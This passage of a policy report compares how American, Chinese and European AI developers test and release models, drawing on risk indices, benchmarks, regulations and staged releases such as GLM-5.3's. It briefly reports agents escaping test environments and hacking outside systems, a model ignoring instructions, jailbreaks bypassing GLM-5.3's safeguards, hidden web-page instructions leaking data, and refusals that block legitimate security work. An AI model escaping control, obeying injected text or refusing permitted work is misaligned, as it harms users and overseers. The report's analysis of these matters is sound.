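| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT made most of its results anonymous, so it is hard to say whether the spread is between the three companies or within them. A company's older and smaller models may well be less safe than its flagship, so the spread could be quite large even if all three companies worked in the same way. CAICT tested no foreign models, so the results cannot show whether China differs from other countries, but they do show that a Chinese government body is willing to rate Chinese models as high-risk. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, which fits the American finding that some Chinese models are vulnerable to attack.

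The Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI compares Chinese and foreign models on one platform, with a risk index for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In its early results, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models posed consistently low risk in all four. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax models rose sharply at first, though their risk of helping with cyberattacks later fell. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

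Concordia AI's early results are good support for the top of the Future of Life Institute's ranking, because they come from a Chinese organisation that tested models rather than grading company policies. Of the three benchmarks in the table above, only the CAIS tests also put Anthropic and OpenAI first, though all three match the index in placing Mistral last. They differ from the index in the middle of the ranking, where Google DeepMind's overall index score is more than twice Alibaba's, but Qwen beats Gemini on all three benchmarks. Meta's lead over the Chinese companies in the index cannot be checked this way without test results for its model.

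American and Chinese developers differ a great deal in what they publish about safety, but much less in how their models respond to ordinary harmful requests. The difference in resistance to deliberate attack is somewhere in between. The best American models resist attacks better than the best Chinese ones, but resistance varies widely within each country, and testers' comparisons have been somewhat unfair. Little is publicly known about what engineers in any country do before a launch. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company in any region had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI's outside testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

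Developers' practices may also have changed since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. By the end of October, Concordia AI had reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and steps to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

### Developers outside the United States, China and France

There is little evidence on other countries. None of these comparisons grades or tests a model from a developer in South Korea, Japan, Canada or the Gulf states. The Future of Life Institute chose its companies mainly from a public ranking of the most capable models, then made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. The US government's published assessments concentrate on Chinese models because evaluating them is one of CAISI's tasks under the president's AI plan.

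This gap in the comparisons doesn't mean that developers in those countries neglect safety. At least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but only five of the nine companies in the index have one, so the index omits some companies with frameworks. A fairer test of national differences would include them. Adding several developers from one country outside the United States and China would be especially useful. Because Mistral is the only European company in the index, nobody can tell whether its practices reflect a French or European approach to AI safety or just the habits of one firm.

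## What accounts for the differences between AI developers?

Explanations of the gap between Chinese and American developers often begin with the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety, such as preventing accidents, and security, such as keeping out attackers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Triolo writes that in China *anquan* has more often meant public safety and social stability, while the Western debate has focused on catastrophes and loss of control. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that in practice the word meant security and control of information.

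A participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks noticed a similar gap. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Chinese side was mainly concerned with American chip restrictions, model filing, content rules and copyright, while the Americans worried about future AI agents that might deceive people or get out of control. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation.

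Developers also seem to have different ideas of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Graylin found that Chinese labs think of it as a system "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. Someone who pictures a capable employee may worry less about losing control than someone who pictures a superhuman mind. But OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work, so the definitions differ less than the attitudes toward AGI do.

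Almost all of this evidence comes from conversations. The people quoted from Shanghai are mostly unnamed, and the account of the unofficial talks comes from one person. The Americans who join such talks probably do so because they already worry about catastrophic risk. Researchers once asked 9,400 airline pilots in several countries the same questions, but no one seems to have published a similar survey of AI engineers.

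Chinese documents only partly support the values explanation. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) agrees that control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. But it also describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document from September 2025 to which experts from Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework warns that terrorists could learn about weapons from AI systems and that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones. It also proposes "circuit breakers" for systems that escape human control. Its drafters evidently considered these dangers part of *anquan*. The German *Sicherheit* also covers both safety and security, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, so the vocabulary is weak evidence of what engineers test.

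Attitudes in China also vary too much, and have changed too quickly, to be deep national values. Triolo saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about AI safety within a year. He describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, as increasingly treating safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. Graylin, at the same conference, found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities. Both can be right, because institutes with a mandate to study frontier risks have reasons to take those risks seriously, and a company selling a chatbot may not have the same reasons.

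National values may influence governments more than developers. Yang and colleagues argue that competing economic interests and technical disagreements cannot fully explain why AI policies diverge. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* also attributes the divergence partly to values, along with each region's industry structure and how its government works, but does not rank the three. If that is right, national values affect most engineers through the rules they have to follow.

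### What the rules ask engineers to do

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has a fairly definite list of tasks. Besides the filing, security assessment and labels, it must keep records of where its training data came from and make the model refuse certain requests, as the Future of Life Institute explains. The national standard for doing the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met the binding rules, so ignoring it is risky. Companies also study draft rules and start complying early.

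Hardly any of this work concerns weapons or loss of control. For example, a draft Shanghai standard lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as possible high-risk capabilities, but it specifically requires testing only for help with cyberattacks. An engineer who worked through the current Chinese requirements would spend far more time on forbidden content than on biological weapons, whatever she believed about AI.

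The reports from Shanghai fit this institutional explanation well. Graylin and colleagues found that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority of their own, and already consider the rules a burden. A lab that cared little about safety would also call the rules a burden, so that complaint alone doesn't establish the cause. Some companies also do more than the rules require. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some safety research of its own and Alibaba with two layers of safety work, one in its Qwen team and one in its security team.

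In the United States, companies wrote their policies first, and states then built laws around them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to large frontier developers. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. The developer follows its own safety framework in these assessments, so it still has a large say in what it tests and what result would stop a launch. The laws give reluctant companies a reason to have a framework, but they don't make all frameworks equally demanding.

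The federal government has no general AI statute, but it can still intervene. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. American developers therefore have to plan for sudden orders as well as published rules.

The European Union's AI Act applies its safety duties only to the largest models, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act requires their developers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" but doesn't make clear what that involves. The voluntary Code of Practice provides the detail. Signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations, such as trying to make the model misbehave or measuring how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Another team should be able to repeat these tests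 and get the same result.

The Code also covers how a company organises itself. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the company must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture", much as the IAEA asked nuclear operators to do after Chernobyl. This idea of safety is not purely European, as the chairs who drafted the safety chapter included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

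| Rules | Main work before release | Who sees the results | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Filing, security assessment, content controls, labels | Mostly regulators | Whether to test for biological weapons or loss of control |
| US states | Catastrophic-risk assessment under the company's own framework | The public, in summary | Many of the tests and limits |
| European Union | State-of-the-art evaluations, named risk roles | Mostly the EU's AI Office | Much of what counts as safe enough |

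Even the European rules leave important choices to engineers and managers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. One company could therefore test for a week and another for three months, and both could meet the same European requirement.

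### Mistral under the strictest law

Mistral received the lowest grade in the index, although its home region has the strictest law of the three. If European caution shaped European engineers, the company should be among the most careful. But in June 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation in order to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down. The following month he again played down apocalyptic risks and promised to catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

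Mensch could be expressing a different French value, the desire for national independence that once sustained the gas-graphite reactor. Mistral advertises its latest model as "Built for AI sovereignty". But European values would then explain both a strict law and a company's impatience with talk of danger, and an explanation that fits both predicts very little. Mistral also sells independence, so the slogan would make commercial sense even if nobody at the company felt strongly about sovereignty.

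Mistral's grade shows how the company behaved before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules on AI models, so the law's failure to lift the grade may not count against the institutional explanation. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the rules became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures.

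Timing alone can't explain the difference, because American companies faced the same date. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) described how OpenAI was matching its work to the Code. Mistral had also signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but had no published framework. The American companies also had to meet state laws, which may have given them another reason to publish. Signatories don't have to publish a framework in full, so Mistral may have shown regulators something that the index's reviewers never saw.

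Mistral's next large model gives some evidence from after August. It is probably big enough for the Act's safety duties. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip managed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a reasonable guess for that generation, the cluster would reach the legal threshold in about a month:

10²⁵ ÷ (3,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 30 days

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its online service on 6 October and held back the weights until the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, other vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with less moderation and more cyber ability. When Mistral released the weights, it also published figures on how often the model refused malicious requests.

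This staged release came two months after enforcement began, so the law may have encouraged it. But Large 4 was also Mistral's most capable model and unusually good at cybersecurity, and the company hoped to sell it to some of the same kinds of organisation that tested it. Mensch was still dismissing talk of catastrophe that month, which suggests that the extra testing did not result from a change in his views.

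The AI Office may also turn out to be a weak enforcer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If Mistral still has not published a framework after a year or two of real enforcement, the institutional explanation will be much harder to defend for Europe.

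### One country, five companies

Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI, though both are American companies subject to the same federal government and state laws, so neither national values nor national law can explain the gap. The Future of Life Institute identifies some differences inside the companies. Anthropic has an official responsible for its safety framework, and it publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave. At xAI, the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a release decision.

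Companies can also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after its leadership changed. The organisational explanation predicts such rapid movement, though rankings can mislead. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and the new edition added indicators on military use and serious incidents, so part of its fall may be due to changes in the information reviewers had.

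A founder's beliefs about AI safety seem to affect a company's practices only if they lead to hiring safety staff and giving them real authority. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has also warned about AI for years and supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, but the reviewers saw a gap between his statements and his company's conduct. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

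Owners can make a company act differently from what its managers say. Reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with the behaviour of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Freedom from the usual commercial pressure doesn't necessarily improve safety. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, yet it has the lowest score of the three Chinese companies. A lab that doesn't need to please customers may use that freedom to pursue capability, much as France's CEA used its financial freedom to pursue plutonium.

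"The organisation" risks becoming a name for everything that nationality fails to explain. The founders, staff and owners of the five American companies all differ, so nobody can say which of these matters most. It would help to know how many people at each company work on safety tests, and how often they have delayed a launch.

Some changes also happened at several companies together. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The four companies have different founders and owners and are unlikely to have made these changes independently, so competition is the simpler explanation.

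### Chips, catching up and open weights

Chinese developers often attribute their limited testing to a shortage of chips. Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese frontier labs still train largely on Nvidia hardware they access through partners abroad, and their engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. Several people argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because labs that are short of computing power will test less thoroughly.

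The argument is somewhat convincing. Testing an AI agent on a long simulated cyberattack takes many hours of computing, and testers have to repeat the test because the results vary. A lab with few chips must choose between running such tests, training its next model and serving paying customers.

Defenders of the controls reply that slowing Chinese labs is the purpose of the policy. They cite projections made in Congress that China will not produce its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 chip until 2028. Slowing the labs is a somewhat different issue from how much they test their models, since a delay could reduce the danger from Chinese models even if each one got less testing. Graylin thinks the controls do place a real burden on Chinese labs, but that the labs have adapted enough that tightening the controls further would achieve less.

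Comparing companies is a more direct way to judge whether chip scarcity explains the differences. Mistral and xAI face no American chip controls, yet Mistral's grade is below that of every Chinese company in the index. Z.ai, which has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, has the highest score among the Chinese companies. Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's newest chips in Southeast Asia, yet the safeguards on its Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. Scarcity probably reduces the amount of compute-intensive testing, though no lab has shown that it would use extra chips for safety. Scarcity can't explain why a company publishes nothing, because publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy requires no chips.

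Differences in model capability also matter, because weaker models may never reach the thresholds that call for stronger precautions. Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and then had to show that its precautions reduced the risk.

A company's position in the AI race may also affect its attitude to regulation. Rules that a leader already follows can be an obstacle to a company trying to catch up, which is roughly Mensch's complaint. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European Code. Of two American companies behind them, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined to sign. Position explains that split better than nationality does, though Mistral signed despite being further behind.

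Commercial reasons also seem to explain most decisions about open weights. Chinese lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models more closed for business reasons. Few people in China pay for text models, so a growing share of the labs' income comes from abroad. Kristy Loke, who co-wrote the report, sees a longer-running national strategy of openness that American sanctions have encouraged since 2018. The two accounts are compatible, since official approval makes a commercial choice safer. That approval may not last. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models.

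Mistral makes the same choice under a very different government. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. The suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that this could happen. A bank or hospital that runs the model on its own computers doesn't depend on an American company's policies or on orders from the US government.

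These customers may also want a model that refuses less. In one test, a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it. Mistral says that Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Security teams often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can repair it, so refusals that protect the public from malicious users can also prevent these teams from doing their jobs. Which requests a model should refuse therefore depends partly on who its customers are.

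Mistral still wants its model to turn away obvious attackers. It measured how often open-weight models refused malicious cyber requests:

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 51% |

Every model in Mistral's comparison is open-weight, so it avoids the unequal filters that complicated CAISI's tests. The gap between the best and worst of the three Chinese models is wider than the gap between the best Chinese model and either Western one. But Mistral was testing its own competitors, and Google's Gemma is far smaller than Large 4, so the exact ranking means little.

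### Which explanation fits which practice

No single explanation covers everything developers do. For each of five practices, the table gives the explanation that currently fits best and evidence that could overturn it.

| Practice | Best explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content controls, filing and labels | Institutions | Chinese companies doing the same work where no rule requires it |
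| Testing for weapons and loss of control | The organisation in the United States, institutions in China | Chinese labs still not testing after a binding rule tells them to |
| Publishing frameworks and test results | Institutions and the organisation together | Mistral publishing nothing after years of enforcement |
| Releasing weights | Circumstances | Labs staying open after it stops paying |
| Promises to pause | Circumstances, mainly competition | A leader restoring its promise while rivals race on |

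Shared national values seem to have the weakest direct effect on what engineers do, but their indirect effect may be large, because China's concern with political stability helped produce the content rules that its developers now spend so much time on. Institutions probably account for most of the difference in daily work between China and the United States, and the individual organisation probably accounts for most of the difference among American companies.

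Researchers have not seen the security assessments that Chinese companies file, or the internal records of decisions to launch or delay a model. No study has followed individual AI developers into different countries, as Kagan and Axelrad's did with multinationals. A frontier developer that tested the same model for American, European and Chinese regulators would be an ideal subject. Failing that, researchers could ask OpenAI or Anthropic which tests they added for the European Code and would drop without it.

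## Are AI developers' practices moving together or apart?

Rules, managers and competition can change within months, so the differences between American, Chinese and European AI developers may not last. In August 2026 a Chinese company withheld a model's weights because of safety concerns, a few months after American companies began to restrict access to their models that were best at hacking.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

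Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and extended the later stages of training, partly by letting the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai wrote in the *GLM-5.3* model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". In Z.ai's tests, the model was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks.

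| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks from real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed out of 869, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai therefore delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, during which selected security partners would evaluate the model and the company would strengthen its safeguards. According to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, the safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

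Before the launch, Z.ai also tested the model on real software with researchers from two Chinese universities and several security firms. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. This is good evidence of the model's ability, but not of whether it would refuse to help a criminal. The model card lists results for 16 benchmarks, all of which also measure ability.

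Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, under a different licence from the very permissive one it had used for GLM-5.2 (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Outsiders could now test the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this result. Mistral, another competitor, found that GLM-5.3 refused 87% of malicious cyber requests. Both figures could be right, since a model may refuse a plain request but comply with a disguised one. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate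 tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

American companies have put longer-lasting limits on access. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview in April only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. It offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, and OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these permanent restrictions with Z.ai's temporary ones. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Two weeks is also a short head start for defenders, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw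 before they publish it.

Z.ai presents openness as part of the defence, arguing that small security teams and people who maintain open-source software need these tools too and shouldn't have to depend on a few closed providers. The argument gained some force when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and staff there investigated with GLM-5.2 because guardrails had stopped American models from helping. But attackers get the same tool, and three days after the announcement OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that models like this one would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

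He may have been too alarmed. When British and American testers ran Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks that July, the Chinese model never managed to run code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. This is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3, because in Z.ai's tests it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

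The timing suggests that Anthropic, Z.ai and Mistral each became more careful when their own models became dangerous enough to worry about. Z.ai adopted a staged release about four months after Anthropic, and Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 two months after that. UK AISI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released in early and mid-2025. Z.ai also imitated Anthropic to some extent, as Baptista and Chen noticed that its announcement echoed the language of Anthropic's scheme. Three cases are too few to separate the two causes, but neither has much to do with national character.

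### Promises and tests that crossed borders

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries, including Anthropic, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. An industry alliance within the research institute CAICT organised the Chinese commitments.

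The record of compliance is poor. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled their promises, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek did not join when Chinese companies renewed their own pledge that July. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai or Mistral, so Chinese companies are not the only ones to have broken the Seoul promise. These pledges brought companies' stated principles closer together much more than their practices.

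The evidence that testing methods have spread is stronger. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. Chinese researchers had previously given little attention to dangers such as models that deceive strategically or help people with biological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in the risks it studied and the methods it used. The laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, a software tool that Britain's AI Security Institute had built and released for free. Inspect may spread partly because a government paid for its early development, as with the light-water reactor.

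But the Shanghai laboratory is a state-backed institute, and its methods don't automatically reach companies like DeepSeek. Official standards are one possible route. In March 2026 TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, set up a working group on AI safety and made the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, its chair. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

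Loss of control has meanwhile moved in and out of Chinese tests and official documents.

| Date | Document or test | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CAICT's first safety benchmark | Included related topics such as "appeal for power" |
| 2025 | CAICT's published results | Covered only hallucination and the security of coding models |
| Late 2025 | A state-affiliated think tank's safety report | Acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority |
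| February 2026 | CAICT's second benchmark | Added loss of control, deception and self-awareness |
| September 2026 | TC260's governance framework | Made preventing it one of five principles |

Because of the narrowing that ChinAI noticed in 2025, we can't assume that every item on a Chinese test list will have a published result. The same caution applies to the 2026 benchmark, since the tests that CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of it. The first results covered agents that run on phones and other devices, and many of those agents didn't reliably refuse malicious tasks.

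The latest governance document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further than its predecessors in the risks it describes. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people might not be able to foresee or control the speed and direction of its development. American researchers express a similar concern, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes policymakers in the two countries as facing some of the same risks. However, the framework is only guidance, so a Chinese company can still launch a chatbot without testing for loss of control.

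Legislators have also borrowed from abroad, especially when deciding which models to regulate. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶ calculations during training, ten times the European Union's. The 10²⁶ figure first appeared in a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The tenfold difference matters to a company of Mistral's size, whose cluster would need about 30 days to reach the European threshold and about 300 to reach the higher one. China's main requirements depend instead on whether a company offers its model to the public.

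### Looser promises to pause

Companies can copy each other's weakened commitments as easily as their precautions. Four American companies, including OpenAI, have loosened their promises to pause. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A company can reasonably argue for such a clause, because if an equally dangerous model is already available, its own restraint protects few people and loses business to a less careful competitor. But the clause works badly when every company has one. Suppose three companies each promise not to release a model that can break into a well-defended network unless a rival does so first. If a fourth company, which has promised nothing, releases such a model, the other three can follow without breaking their word, and the least careful of the four has in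 effect set the standard.

That fourth company could be in any country. If a Beijing company released an open-weight model with weak safeguards, developers in San Francisco might relax their own practices without rewriting any policy. Engineers in the two cities would then work more alike, but in a way that made the public less safe.

Neither government seemed eager to prevent this in autumn 2026. When several American AI leaders renewed their calls that September to slow frontier development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

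### Do the pressures that united aviation act on AI?

Countries' aviation rules became similar because aircraft cross borders, a few companies build the large ones, countries share accident findings, and regulators can bar foreign aircraft. Insurers may also have contributed a little.

AI models cross borders even more easily than aircraft do. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month. An airliner needs a certificate that foreign inspectors can examine when it lands, but a company can usually install a foreign model without asking anyone. The rules for AI may therefore stay national even as the danger becomes international.

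One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by an Austrian programmer and used around the world. China responded to it quickly and fairly thoroughly, but drew up the guidance for itself. According to AI Safety in China, the agent spread so fast there in early 2026 that several agencies issued warnings. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's mascot, and TC260 drafted a guide that covered everything from installation to removal. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed a pledge on agent safety in February.

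Only a few developers make frontier models so far, which ought to help regulators agree. Open weights weaken this advantage, because the original developer no longer controls the final product. Other people have posted 40 variants of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, most of them compressed copies that need less memory. An airline would need approval to alter a wing, but anyone with computing power and some skill can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model.

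*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. No treaty requires a shared inquiry into such accidents, as one does for plane crashes, so engineers in other countries learn mainly what the companies and their victims choose to publish.

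Insurers would have a reason to inspect AI developers, as they once inspected British boilers, only if the law made someone pay for the damage AI causes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal to borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator of a plant responsible for an accident and requires insurance or a government guarantee. It isn't obvious who the operator of an AI model would be. If a hospital runs a modified copy of a Chinese model on its own computers, the hospital, the person who modified the model and the original developer could each blame the others. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

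Market access is probably the strongest of these pressures. American developers revised their frameworks as European deadlines approached, and Chinese labs also have some reason to satisfy foreign customers. But market access has little effect between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have no reason to follow its labelling rules. Countries also find it harder to keep out a developer that posts free weights publicly than one that sells a service.

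### Copying, secrecy and speed

If two developers run identical tests but only one publishes its model's weights, the public may end up with very different protection. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but they could not withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. A government that wanted practices to converge might therefore care more about whether developers publish weights than about which tests they run.

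Secrecy slows the spread of good methods, because AI engineers can copy only what their rivals publish. An aircraft engineer in Toulouse, by contrast, can read the American rules in full. The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect because the British had made it public. Companies are understandably more guarded about their tests for biological weapons, since a detailed question could give a hint to someone trying to make one.

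AI practices also change far faster than aviation's did. Staged release of a dangerous model spread from an American company to a Chinese one in four months and to a French one in six, while the American and European aviation regulators still disagree after decades of cooperation. Fast change can also make safety practices worse, as the weakened pause promises show. Because practices change so fast, any comparison of countries soon goes out of date.

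Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and its politics. The works repeatedly mention the same obstacles to applying those lessons. AI is software, so inspectors can't count or weigh it as they can uranium. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. And nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about the danger that followed Hiroshima. One of the works, which proposes controlling AI through its chips, concedes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

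Any historical comparison has limits. The nuclear age happened only once, and nobody can rerun the 1940s under a different policy. The choice of period also matters. Early works compared AI with the discovery of fission, while more recent ones tend to look at reactor regulation and arms treaties. Hatz suggests that "the most relevant analogy might shift faster than the research cycle".

Even so, she defends the comparison. A policy that worked for reactors but would fail for AI is still instructive, because the reason it would fail shows how the two technologies differ. Radical proposals from the past, such as putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, can also make people take ambitious ideas for AI more seriously. Her defence is persuasive, but her sample favours it, because she included only works that discussed a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. Anyone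 who thought the analogy worthless was therefore unlikely to be included.

Aviation's history seems useful for identifying pressures to look for, but it can't be used to predict how strong they will be in a different industry. It could also mislead, because aviation regulators never had to worry that sharing a safety method would help a military rival. In one model in Hatz's review, which combines an arms race with a patent race, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging companies to deploy immature systems sooner. If that model is right, the narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI models gives developers the same dangers to test for at about the same time, but leaves them less time to test.

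### Export controls and rival markets

So far, developers have moved closer together on which dangers they recognise and how they stage a release, but much less on what they publish or whether they make their model weights public. Government policy could now make their practices diverge.

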